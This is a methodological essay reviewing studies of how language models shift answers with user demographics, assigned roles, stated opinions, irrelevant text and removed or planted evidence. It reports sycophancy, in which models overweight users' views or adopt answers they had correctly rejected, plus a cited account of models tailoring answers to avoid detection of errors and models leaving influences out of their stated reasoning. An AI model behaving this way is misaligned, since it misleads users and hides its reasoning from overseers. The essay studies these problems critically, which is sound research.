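Users rarely state their demographics, but their writing can reveal them. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people had held with chatbots and placed each one before questions on medicine, law, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. They recorded the probabilities that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B assigned to "yes" and "no" or, for salary questions, the salary the models recommended.

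In some subjects, more than half of the questions got significantly different answers for Black and white users, or for women and men, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance at a 5% significance level. But most of the average shifts were small. The largest average salary gap by ethnicity or gender was just over $400. For yes/no questions, the average shifts by gender and ethnicity were roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds, or at most about 2.5 percentage points.

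The medical and legal results probably overstate how often answers change, because Kearney and colleagues kept the questions on which each model was least certain. The averages across questions may also look more precise than they are. Each conversation precedes every question in a subject, but the regression for these averages treats each answer as if it came from a different conversation. Adding questions does not make up for a limited number of people, as with the 70 famous people in the previous section.

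The conversations were not randomly assigned, so the groups differ in what they discussed as well as in how they wrote. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, and some people may have stated who they were. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so a difference between Black and white users could reflect region as much as race.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) keeps the topic fixed by having language models rewrite each of 3,000 consumer complaints in 36 styles. The styles vary the writer's apparent age, education, income and location, and the models were instructed to preserve every fact. This is a paired design for writing style, provided that the rewrites do preserve the facts.

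Kearney and colleagues checked whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. But their questions about politically charged facts have right answers, so adding an answer key would make it possible to regress forecast errors on the cue. The forecast should be the probability of the right answer rather than of "yes", because a cue that made a model less accurate would lower the probability of "yes" on some questions and raise it on others, and the two effects could cancel.

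### Six ways to signal an identity

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of demographic signal affects the conclusions. They gave seven models a name or an explicit statement, such as the user's gender, in either the system prompt or the user's message. They also used earlier conversations written by people or language models. For each signal, they looked for significant differences between groups in 24 comparisons, covering eight tasks and three attributes (age, gender and race).

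A name in the system prompt produced one significant difference, and an explicit statement in the user's message produced 20. Human conversations, which Weeber and colleagues consider the most realistic signal, produced nine. At least one other signal led to exactly the same differences between groups in only two of those nine cases.

The direction of the effect can also differ between implicit and explicit cues. Kearney and colleagues found that models recommended lower starting salaries to older users, though most conversations at most implied the user's age. When Weeber and colleagues stated the age outright, models recommended up to $5,000 more to older users on questions from the same benchmark. The two studies also differed in the models they tested, but a model may well infer professional experience from a stated age and not from an older person's writing.

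Weeber and colleagues also report that results under different signals correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. Most of that agreement can come from differences between the questions, even when the signals shift the answers. Suppose average answers differ between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, and each signal adds unrelated shifts with a standard deviation of 7 points. Results under two signals would still correlate at 30²/(30² + 7²), or 0.95.

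The count for human conversations is less reliable than the count for explicit statements, which differ only in the attribute. Each group had only five conversations, and their content was not controlled, so a group could stand out because one member had talked about something unusual.

A model can also infer the wrong identity from a conversation. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that three small open-weight models inferred users' gender from stereotyped interests, sometimes even after the user had stated a different gender. In the paper's example, a man asks about clothing design and the model infers that he is a woman. An analyst who groups conversations by users' real gender would underestimate the effect of the gender the model inferred.

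Companies should test the signals their products supply to the model. A company whose chatbot stores users' names should test names, and one that stores whole conversations should test those too.

### When a user's background is relevant

One of Kearney and colleagues' legal questions is whether a user can refuse to let an employer track their phone. The right answer may depend on the country. If earlier conversations reveal that one user lives in Germany and another in Texas, different answers may both be correct, and a model would be wrong to ignore the country.

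A cue is relevant if it changes the probability of the outcome once the question is known. If a cue is relevant, the analyst needs a separate key for each version of the question. A change in the forecast is an error only to the extent that the change in the key does not justify it.

Demographics are relevant to many medical questions. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness with nausea is a heart attack symptom for many women but would not be an emergency for most men. A doctor checked Kearney and colleagues' medical questions to make sure that the user's demographics should not affect the advice. Zhang and colleagues automate a similar check by asking a language model whether removing an identity would change the information needed to answer. Having a specialist review those judgments would be sensible, because a model that wrongly treats an identity as relevant when answering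 may make the same mistake when checking.

In logs of real use, groups also ask different questions, as in the first section's example of product launches. Suppose that, whoever asks, a model is 90% accurate on easy questions with 90% confidence, and 60% accurate on hard ones with 80% confidence. If 80% of one group's questions are easy and 40% of the other's are, the model is 84% accurate for the first group and 72% accurate for the second. The error regression then gives a slope of −0.08 for the second group, although the model ignores who is asking. Question effects would remove this gap, but only if both groups had asked the same questions. An analyst can arrange that by resending the logged questions to the model with the users' backgrounds swapped.

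### Different passages or different readings

A model that searches a long document before answering can treat users differently by finding different passages or by interpreting the same passages differently. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects using 3,575 annual and quarterly reports that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

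Twelve models were given one of nine investor roles, such as short seller, or a neutral role. Each model returned a personalised score and an evidence score, both from −1 (bearish) to +1 (bullish). Models were instructed to keep the evidence score independent of the role. In one condition, the role influenced which eight passages the model received, while in another, the model received the same eight passages regardless of role.

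With s for the evidence score, they estimated

s_if = α_i + β_f + ε_if

for report i and role f, with the neutral role as the baseline. The intercept α_i plays the same part as the question effects above. These are the short seller's coefficients for four of the models:

| Model | Role affects the passages | Same passages for all roles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.74 | −0.72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.36 | −0.33 |
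| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | +0.01 |

Across the four roles with the strongest signals, the average effect was 0.20, and 69% of it remained when all roles got the same passages. That percentage is an average over models, so Gemma 4 31B, which hardly responded to the roles, counts as much as Llama 3.1 8B. Dividing the total effect with identical passages by the total effect with different ones gives about 81%. By either measure, most of the effect comes from how the models read the evidence.

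Individual filings can differ from this pattern. On a Coca-Cola filing, the long-only investor's score was 1.20 higher than the short seller's when the roles affected the choice of passages, and 0.50 higher when they did not. Asaad and colleagues say that interpretation explains most of the 1.20 gap, but their figures imply that the choice of passages explains 58% of it. The filing is unrepresentative because they picked it for having the largest gap when the roles affected the choice of passages.

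The study has no answer key, so it measures distance from the neutral score rather than error, and the neutral score is not necessarily the better one. The models' stated confidence stayed around 0.7 to 0.8 for every role, so it can't be used to detect these differences.

Part of the effect may come from conflicting instructions. The short seller's prompt includes the instruction to "probe for accounting concerns, hidden liabilities, and downside risk", which is hard to reconcile with a neutral score. When Asaad and colleagues instead described the *user* as focused on downside risk, the effect shrank by 51% to 87%, depending on the model. This description was also milder than the role, so the wording could explain some of the reduction.

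Roles matter less when the text leaves less room for interpretation. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the median role effect was 0.14 for the company reports, 0.11 for summaries of medical trials and 0.01 for court opinions.

### When model answers become data

Researchers now use language models to label thousands of texts and then analyse the labels. They often defend this by reporting that the labels are, say, 95% accurate. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) explain why high accuracy is not a sufficient defence.

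Let V be the label that a careful human reader would give, V̂ the model's label and W the variable of interest, such as the writer's education. A regression of V̂ on W gives

β = β* + λ

where β* is the slope that the human labels would give and λ is the slope from regressing the labelling error, V̂ − V, on W. This is the error regression with its sign reversed. A cue effect in the labels therefore goes straight into the research finding.

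Suppose 30% of complaints from each of two groups are serious. A model wrongly marks 5% of all complaints from one group as serious, and wrongly marks 5% of all complaints from the other as not serious. It is 95% accurate for both groups, but its labels give rates of 35% and 25%, a ten-point gap where none exists. A model that was 80% accurate, with the same errors in both groups, would show no gap.

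The remedy is to estimate λ on a random subset labeled by people and subtract it from β. (The published formula has a plus sign, but the definitions and the text imply a minus.) In the complaints example, with 5,000 complaints split equally between the groups and 250 of them labeled by people, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 3 points, compared with about 6 using the human labels alone.

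Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained annotators had already sorted by topic. They drew samples of 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250 of them. Without the correction, many estimates were badly biased, and changing the model or the prompt could change an estimate's size and even its sign. The corrected estimates were reliably unbiased, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time.

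The researcher's own chatbot profile can cause the same problem. In DeepSeek-V3.1, Asaad and colleagues measured profile effects two to four times as large for small companies as for large ones. Effects this uneven can distort comparisons between companies, whereas lowering every company's score equally would not. A researcher whose saved profile mentions a dislike of risk could therefore conclude that small companies publish gloomier reports when the profile caused part of the difference.

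Human labels correct only the model errors that the annotators don't share. If the annotators can see who wrote a complaint and let that affect their judgment, subtracting λ will replace the model's bias with theirs. Removing names and other identifying details before anyone labels the texts would help reduce both biases.

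## Users who state an opinion

A user's opinion about whether a central bank will cut its interest rate might be evidence about the outcome, unlike the user's name. Someone who writes "I think they'll cut in June" may have read the bank's latest statement, so a model that raises its forecast slightly could be using the message properly. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, is an error only if the model gives the opinion more weight than it deserves as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes sycophancy about facts in this way.

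### How far one opinion should move a forecast

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.60 before the user says anything. Users like this one assert the claim with a probability of 0.7 if it is true and 0.5 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability after the user asserts it should be

(0.60 × 0.7) / (0.60 × 0.7 + 0.40 × 0.5) = 0.42/0.62 ≈ 0.68

A model that answers 0.85 has moved 25 points when about 8 were justified, so it has moved 17 points too far.

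That verdict depends on the user's assumed reliability. The user's opinion multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. An answer of 0.85 would be correct if the ratio were about 3.8.

| Asserts the claim if true | Asserts it if false | Likelihood ratio | Correct probability | Verdict on 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 25 points too high |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.68 | 17 points too high |
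| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.78 | 7 points too high |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.86 | 1 point too low |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 0.93 | 8 points too low |

### What BASIL measures

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, get the numbers for Bayes' rule from the model itself. In one task, a model reads the start of a discussion between Wikipedia editors and estimates the probability that it will end in a personal attack. It also estimates how likely another event would be if the discussion did end that way, and if it didn't. Atwell and colleagues use Bayes' rule to combine these three numbers into a posterior, then compare it with the probability of an attack that the model gives when told that the event happened.

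Atwell and colleagues add the opinion separately. In one prompt, the user believes that the discussion will end in an attack because of the event, and in another, a named stranger believes this. A stranger's opinion is also evidence, so the researchers use it as a control and attribute any further shift to the opinion being the user's.

The other tasks were judging whether an action is moral and whether a behaviour is socially acceptable. The six models were small or are now old. Even without an opinion, they departed a long way from Bayes' rule, with root mean squared errors from 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. The average was 0.30 without an opinion and 0.31 with the user's. The shifts caused by the opinions, in log-odds, varied much more:

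| Model | Shift for a stranger's opinion | Further shift for the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Starting from 50%, a shift of 1.16 leads to 76% and a shift of 0.07 to 52%.

These results show that models gave users' opinions more weight than strangers' opinions, but not that they gave them too much, because the Bayesian posterior in BASIL accounts only for the event and ignores the opinion. A model that responded appropriately to the opinion would still move away from that benchmark, or towards it if the model's initial estimate and the opinion were on opposite sides of it.

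Atwell and colleagues also report that the user's opinion increased the error in cases where the model had already overreacted to the event. But they selected cases in which the model's answer was above the Bayesian posterior and then rose further, so the error had to increase.

They tried two kinds of correction. One adjusts the model's prior to match known outcomes, then multiplies the odds of both the model's answer and the Bayesian posterior by the same factor. This significantly reduced the squared error between them but left the ratio of their odds unchanged, except where a probability is exactly 0 or 1. For example, odds of 1 and 2 are 17 percentage points apart as probabilities, while odds of 9 and 18, which have the same ratio, are only 5 points apart. The correction therefore made the gap look smaller without changing how the model weighs evidence. It also left the effect of the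 user's opinion almost unchanged, as expected.

The other correction was to fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers. The further shift for the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a stranger's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The total therefore fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. When the researchers sampled five answers per question, the total rose from 0.51 to 0.77. A version that used preference training reduced the total under both methods. Both versions significantly reduced the Bayesian error.

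### Likelihoods from the model and from the prompt

An analyst could extend BASIL by asking the model how often users would assert the claim if it were true and if it were false. But a model that trusts users too much may also overestimate their reliability when answering these questions. If it answers 0.90 and 0.24, Bayes' rule gives 0.85, and the model passes the test even though real users' reliability justifies only 0.68. The model's own likelihoods can show that its answers are consistent with one another, but not that its trust in users is justified.

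Stating the source's reliability in the prompt removes that freedom. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told models that a predictor with a stated accuracy r had chosen one of four answers. If its errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, the log-odds of the chosen answer should change by

log(3r/(1 − r))

The correct shift towards the suggested answer is zero when the user's stated accuracy is 25%, the same as guessing, and negative below that. Yet Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B moved towards the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 25% or zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but it increased by only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. Both models also moved slightly towards answers from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you".

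Guo and colleagues measured how often each model chose an answer over many attempts, not its stated probability. A model that always picks the likelier answer could switch after a tiny change in belief, so the size of these shifts may be misleading. The direction of the shifts is harder to explain this way. The models are very small, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether large ones behave the same way.

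Larger models respond to a source's reliability. Shapira and colleagues tested two versions each of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5, and all four adopted a suggested answer more often when its source was described as more accurate. When the user and a credible source disagreed, the models usually sided with the source. But they followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, as did the models in BASIL.

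### Testing real opinions against outcomes

With real users and known outcomes, the analyst doesn't have to assume how reliable the users' opinions are. The analyst can run the same error regression with the user's opinion (1 if the user asserts the claim, 0 if not) in place of the cue. A slope of zero means the AI gave the opinion the right weight, a negative slope means it gave too much, and a positive slope means it gave too little.

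In the worked example, the claim is true 68% of the time when users assert it and 47% of the time when they don't. A model that answers 0.85 and 0.47 in these two cases has a slope of −0.17. A model that always answers 0.60 isn't sycophantic, but it has a slope of +0.20 because it ignores the information in users' opinions.

As with the product launches in the first section, the slope can also be negative because users tend to assert claims on subjects where the model is overconfident anyway. To rule this out, the analyst can ask each question without the opinion (f₀) and with it (f₁), then estimate

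y − f₀ = a + k(f₁ − f₀) + v

This is the earlier regression for market prices, with the model's first forecast in place of the price. The coefficient k is the share of the shift that outcomes justify. If opinions moved forecasts by 25 points in either direction and only 8 of those points were justified, k would be about 0.3.

None of these studies ran either regression, but a medical trial shows what the data might look like. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, doctors pasted in their own assessment along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering that assessment, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis followed the doctor's. The researchers checked this by comparing its answers with those it gave when it answered before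 the doctor.

Doctors working without AI scored 75% and the AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract). Although the doctors scored lower, their opinions could still improve the AI's judgments if they made different errors. Determining how much weight those opinions deserved would require outcomes from more than this trial's six cases.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared real users with language models imitating them, using logs of real chatbot conversations. After an assistant challenged something they had said, real users pushed back 24% of the time if a judge model rated the assistant wrong and 19% of the time if it rated the assistant right. Users simulated by GPT-6 Luna pushed back 49% and 21% of the time, respectively.

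The likelihood ratios are about 1.2 for real users and 2.3 for simulated ones. If the assistant is wrong in 20% of such cases, pushback should raise that probability to 24% with real users and 37% with simulated ones. A model that learned from the simulated users would therefore give real objections too much weight. However, when Huang had a different model judge correctness on about 150 of the challenges, both ratios were about 1.9. Pushback from real and simulated users may therefore be equally strong evidence that the assistant is wrong, although the two groups still differed in how often they pushed back.

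### When the experimenter chooses the opinion

Most sycophancy tests use invented opinions. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) had language models write prompts that express varying degrees of belief in 349 propositions. Other models rated the belief expressed in each prompt and the support expressed in the tested model's reply. For each proposition, the researchers regressed support on belief, with both in log-odds. The score is the average slope times 100.

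In conversation, the score for how much a user's belief shifts the model's reply ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2 among current flagship models. A score of 28 means that when the user's belief rises from 50% to 80%, the reply rises from 50% to about 60%. All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, with Fable 5 at 19 and GLM-5.2 at 70. The conversational scores also varied by 8 to 22 points depending on which model wrote the prompts, so Fable 5's score near zero may be the average of a positive slope with one prompt writer and a negative slope with another.

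Botas and colleagues treat zero as the ideal. This is reasonable for their questions because they chose propositions about which users are unlikely to know anything new and removed prompts that contained new evidence. Zero would be a poor target if the user were a doctor describing a patient.

If an experimenter assigns opinions at random, the opinions carry no information about the answers, so any shift is an error in that sample. But the prompt doesn't reveal the random assignment. The model may be applying a rule that suits real users, whose opinions are often informative, and the shift would then be reasonable given the information available. Shapira and colleagues argue that updates should be judged by that standard, since good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer. Their main experiments are even less representative than random assignment, because every suggested answer was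 wrong, including those from sources described as highly accurate.

Estimating k for real users on similar questions would be the best way to decide between these readings. If k is close to 1 and the model moves no further for assigned opinions than for real ones, the model's rule is sound and the experiment is unrepresentative. If k is well below 1, the model overweights real opinions too.

The analyst can also tell the model that the opinion was chosen by a coin toss. A model that treats opinions as evidence should then stop shifting its judgment toward the opinion. The small models that Guo and colleagues tested kept shifting even when the source was no better than chance, so the case that they treat opinions as evidence looks weak.

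A user's possible expertise is an even weaker reason to defer when the model can check the answer, and it can't justify adopting an answer the model has correctly rejected. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models adopted proposed solutions to logic problems 93% to 100% of the time even after correctly rejecting them in a separate check.

Other evidence fits both readings. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) cites a finding that models adopt wrong answers from self-declared experts more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. A rational forecaster might do the same, because a given likelihood ratio moves an uncertain belief further than a confident one. The paper offers a strategic explanation. If users mostly check answers that surprise them, a model can avoid having its errors caught by giving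 answers close to what they expect.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models were trying to please the user by telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false belief still shifted answers about as much as before. This makes a deliberate attempt to please less likely, but a model could have learned in training to give users' opinions too much weight, and keep doing so even when the user won't see the answer. In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, Pan, Fan and colleagues found that training on human preferences increases the weight models give to users' information and that training on reasoning reduces it. Neither kind of training changes how reliable users are, so the resulting weights can't all be right.

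Reducing the weight a model gives to users' opinions can also make it less responsive to other sources, if both depend on the same mechanism. In a test by Shapira and colleagues where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the answer of a source described as trustworthy 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Prompts that discouraged sycophancy also made models less likely to follow the trustworthy sources. In two older open-weight models, removing 1,000 parameters chosen only to reduce sycophancy had the same effect, even when the source was right. A model that gives users' opinions too little weight would do well on a test that measures only movement towards the user, but its error regression would have a positive slope wherever users know something useful.

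## Irrelevant text that flips individual answers

An error regression or a paired design can miss a cue whose effects cancel out across questions. The effects of the earlier sentence about being a rational investor could cancel out this way.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, produced effects like this with meaningless text. They joined random pseudo-words, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", into strings of about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and put these strings before benchmark questions. They used 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), Humanity's Last Exam, and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), plus 190 from GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions). Each model answered every question 20 times without a string and 20 times with one, using each of ten strings twice. Most models had reasoning switched off, and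 the others used their lowest reasoning setting.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy without added text (%) | Mean change (points) | Instability, noise-adjusted (points) | Loss on worst tenth, noise-adjusted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.5, GPQA | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| gpt-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-5.4, SimpleQA | 31.0 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
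| Mistral-Large-3, MMLU-Pro | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3, SimpleQA | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SimpleQA | 41.8 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

The mean accuracy of gpt-5.5 changed by less than a point on all four datasets, but individual answers changed much more, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In one published example, gpt-5.4 correctly named Liverpool as the runner-up in a Champions League group, but answered Napoli when the pseudo-words came first. In another, it chose Z as the vowel without a vertical axis of symmetry, but correctly chose E with the pseudo-words.

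Mean accuracy did change in some cases. Gemini's rose by 8.5 points on GPQA, which is hard to explain, and DeepSeek's fell by 5.9 points on SimpleQA. An ordinary error regression could detect changes of that size. DeepSeek's instability on SimpleQA is only slightly larger than its change in mean accuracy, so most of the answers that flipped probably went from correct to incorrect.

### Instability and its noise floor

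Let s_i0 be the probability that a model answers question i correctly without the added text, and s_ij the probability with string j. The change for that question, averaged over M strings, is

Δ_i = (1/M) Σ_j s_ij − s_i0

Zhang and colleagues define instability as the average absolute change over N questions:

instability = (1/N) Σ_i |Δ_i|

Their other measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average loss on the tenth of questions where accuracy fell most.

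Suppose a model gets each of two questions right half the time. With the added text, its accuracy rises by 20 points on question A and falls by 20 on question B. The mean change is zero and the instability is 20 points. Someone who needs only the answer to B is worse off, even though the expected number of right answers across both questions is the same as before.

Probability forecasts get worse overall. If the model gave the right option a probability of 50% on both question A and question B, and now gives it 70% on A and 30% on B, its average Brier score rises from 0.25 to 0.29.

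The absolute change in measured accuracy can be positive even when the irrelevant text has no effect. If a model's true accuracy on a question is 50% with and without the text, two sets of 20 answers will usually contain different numbers of correct ones, and the measured accuracies will differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average. If the model always answers the question correctly, the difference is zero.

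Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor using only the answers given without added text. For each question, they drew a pretend baseline and ten pretend "context" groups at random from the same 20 answers, then calculated instability as usual. Any instability here comes from chance, so they averaged it over 1,000 repetitions and subtracted that average from the measured instability. For gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the measured instability was 6.7 points and the floor was 2.1, which leaves 4.6.

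The correction matters even more for the worst tenth, because choosing the questions with the largest measured losses also selects for bad luck. For gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, chance alone would have produced 10.6 of the 36.8 points of measured loss. As a check, Zhang and colleagues chose the worst questions using half of the answers and measured a loss of 29.0 points on the other half, close to the 26.2 in the table.

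Subtracting the floor usually makes the estimate of instability too low. In the example of questions A and B, with 20 answers per condition, the measured absolute change would average about 21 points, because noise enlarges some changes and shrinks others. Subtracting the floor of 12.5 leaves about 9, although the true figure is 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction does not give an unbiased estimate of the effect. The instability figures in the table are probably too low. The measure also misses effects that cancel out across strings, so a question on which five strings raise accuracy by 20 points and the other five lower it by 20 counts as perfectly stable.

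An analyst with only one answer per condition cannot separate the effect of the irrelevant text from the model's randomness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models are compared on the same questions, random variation between repeated answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does.

### Letting the cue effect vary

An analyst who suspects that some kinds of question respond differently can add an interaction to the error regression:

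e = a_i + γ₁c + γ₂(c × T) + u

Here c is 1 when the added text is present, and T is 1 for calculations and 0 for factual questions. Suppose A is factual and B is a calculation, and the forecast is the probability assigned to the right option. Then the added text changes the error by γ₁ = −0.20 on factual questions and by γ₁ + γ₂ = +0.20 on calculations. Without the interaction term, these effects would cancel and the slope on c would be zero.

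*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) interprets the coefficients from its job-application experiment in this way. The paper warns that researchers can randomise the applicant's details but not the kind of job, so the interaction does not show that a job's tasks cause the difference. The same caution applies to question types, because calculations may also differ from factual questions in length or difficulty, and either could explain the difference.

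People's decisions can also show effects that average to zero. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 companies. On average, men and women were equally likely to hear back, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. After allowing for sampling error, the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. Industry explained roughly half of that variation, so testing for an interaction between gender and industry would have revealed much of it. Identifying the companies responsible was much harder, and with the false discovery rate limited to 5%, Kline and colleagues could identify only one that discriminated by gender.

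Nobody has found an equally useful grouping for the pseudo-words. Zhang and colleagues asked three models to flag ambiguous questions, but ambiguity predicted neither the size nor the direction of gpt-5.4's changes. The model's uncertainty without the added text predicted their size, with a rank correlation of 0.21, but not their direction. An interaction between the cue and uncertainty would therefore have a slope near zero, and an analyst would have to use the squared change as the outcome instead. (The correlation was 0.66 when the same answers supplied both measures, which shows how much shared noise can inflate it.)

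A test for varying effects doesn't need a grouping. The analyst divides the answers to each question into two halves, each with and without the text, and calculates the change separately in each half. Call the results d₁ and d₂. Both equal the true change plus independent noise, so

E[d₁d₂] = Δ²

Zhang and colleagues used this product to study the size of the changes. The covariance of d₁ and d₂ across questions also provides a simple test, because it estimates the variance of the cue effect. For a large set of questions like A and B, the covariance would be 0.20², or 0.04, which means a standard deviation of 20 points. If the text had no effect, the covariance would average zero, so there is no baseline to subtract.

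To get a p-value, the analyst can shuffle the labels "with text" and "without text" among the answers to each question and see how often the shuffled covariance is at least as large as the real one. This tests whether the text has any effect. Testing whether the effect varies is harder, because the analyst first has to remove the average effect, which is uncertain. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, address this by repeating a randomisation test for each plausible average effect and basing the result on the largest p-value. They point out that rejecting a constant effect doesn't reveal why the effect varies.

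Whether an effect is constant also depends on the scale. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but raises 95% only to 97%. A uniform shift in log-odds would therefore vary in percentage points, but it would move every answer in the same direction.

In *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016), Ding, Feller and Miratrix also estimate how much of the variation known characteristics explain, using a measure similar to R². If these characteristics explain little of it, the analyst knows that the effect varies but can't predict which answers the irrelevant text will change.

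### Fragile questions differ between models

An interaction that works for one model may not work for another. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in different models had an average correlation of 0.00. Noise can't explain this, because the changes in two halves of the same model's answers had an average correlation of 0.73. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have been measured as at least 0.22.

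Further training can also change which questions are sensitive to irrelevant text. In a separate test, the changes in a base version of Gemma correlated at only 0.01 with those in its post-trained version. Auditing one version may therefore do little to predict which answers will flip in the next.

Different kinds of irrelevant text affected some of the same questions. For gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the changes caused by pseudo-words, random tokens, web pages and earlier quiz questions had an average correlation of 0.37. The changes caused by 10-token strings had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100-token strings, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000-token strings.

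Even ten tokens of nonsense changed some answers. This is another reason to compare two prompts with different email addresses, or different biographies, instead of using a prompt with no email address or biography as the baseline.

More reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Asking gpt-4.1 to think step by step lowered its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Even low reasoning effort sharply reduced gpt-5.4's instability, but at high effort the irrelevant text still made it do much worse on some questions.

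### Removing evidence from a forecasting model

Pseudo-words should not change a model's answer, but removing a relevant news article may rightly change its forecast. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's written reasoning changes along with its forecast in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to predict events from news articles. It gives an answer and its confidence in that answer.

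When one article at a time was removed from the prompts for 354 questions, the model's confidence moved by more than five points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated answers to the original prompt.

By contrast, when Sarfati and colleagues inserted a misleading article written by another model, the forecaster adopted the false evidence and openly cited it on 81.2% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

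The 23% figure is uncertain because each confidence estimate was an average of only three answers. If repeated answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, chance alone would move the average by more than five points in 35% of cases, as often as it actually did. In some of the 107 cases, the article may have had no effect, so there was nothing to disclose in the reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues corrected the change in reasoning for random variation, and a similar correction for the change in confidence would show how much this affects the 23% figure.

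A model can also change its answer without changing its confidence. If removing an article makes the model switch from 60% confidence in one candidate to 60% in another, the measured change in confidence is zero.

### What internal measurements add

Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would be correct. After they removed or inserted an article, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated confidence in 84% of cases, and in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed. A probe could therefore help where written reasoning omits an influence, as Claude's usually did with famous users. But this agreement doesn't prove that the article caused the change, because random variation in an answer could move both the probe's estimate and the stated confidence.

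Probes could also help locate a distortion that the error regression finds. An analyst could run the regression with the model's stated confidence and again with the probe's estimate. If the cue predicts errors only in the stated confidence, it probably affects how the model reports its confidence more than the underlying estimate. If it predicts errors in both, it probably acts earlier, on the estimate itself. None of these studies ran that comparison, but the probe is a reasonable forecaster, with a calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence.

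Activations can also reveal a cue's influence that the chosen output measure misses. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied three small, old open-weight models. They used the difference between a model's activations for expert and novice statements to score how strongly it represented each user as an expert. Users' demographics changed this score more than they changed the reading level of the answers. Some differences appeared only for particular occupations, so an average over occupations could hide them. The evidence on gender and race is unclear, because the text describes differences but a figure caption seems to indicate that none were significant.

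To test whether this internal measure affects decisions, Fuentes and Mueller altered it in a hiring task. Shifting Gemma-2-2B's activations towards "expert" raised the share of candidates it recommended from 49.6% to 74.6%, and shifting them towards "novice" lowered it to 24.8%. The measure can clearly influence decisions, but the differences between demographic groups may be too small to do so, and an analyst still needs to use the model's outputs to show that a cue changed an answer.

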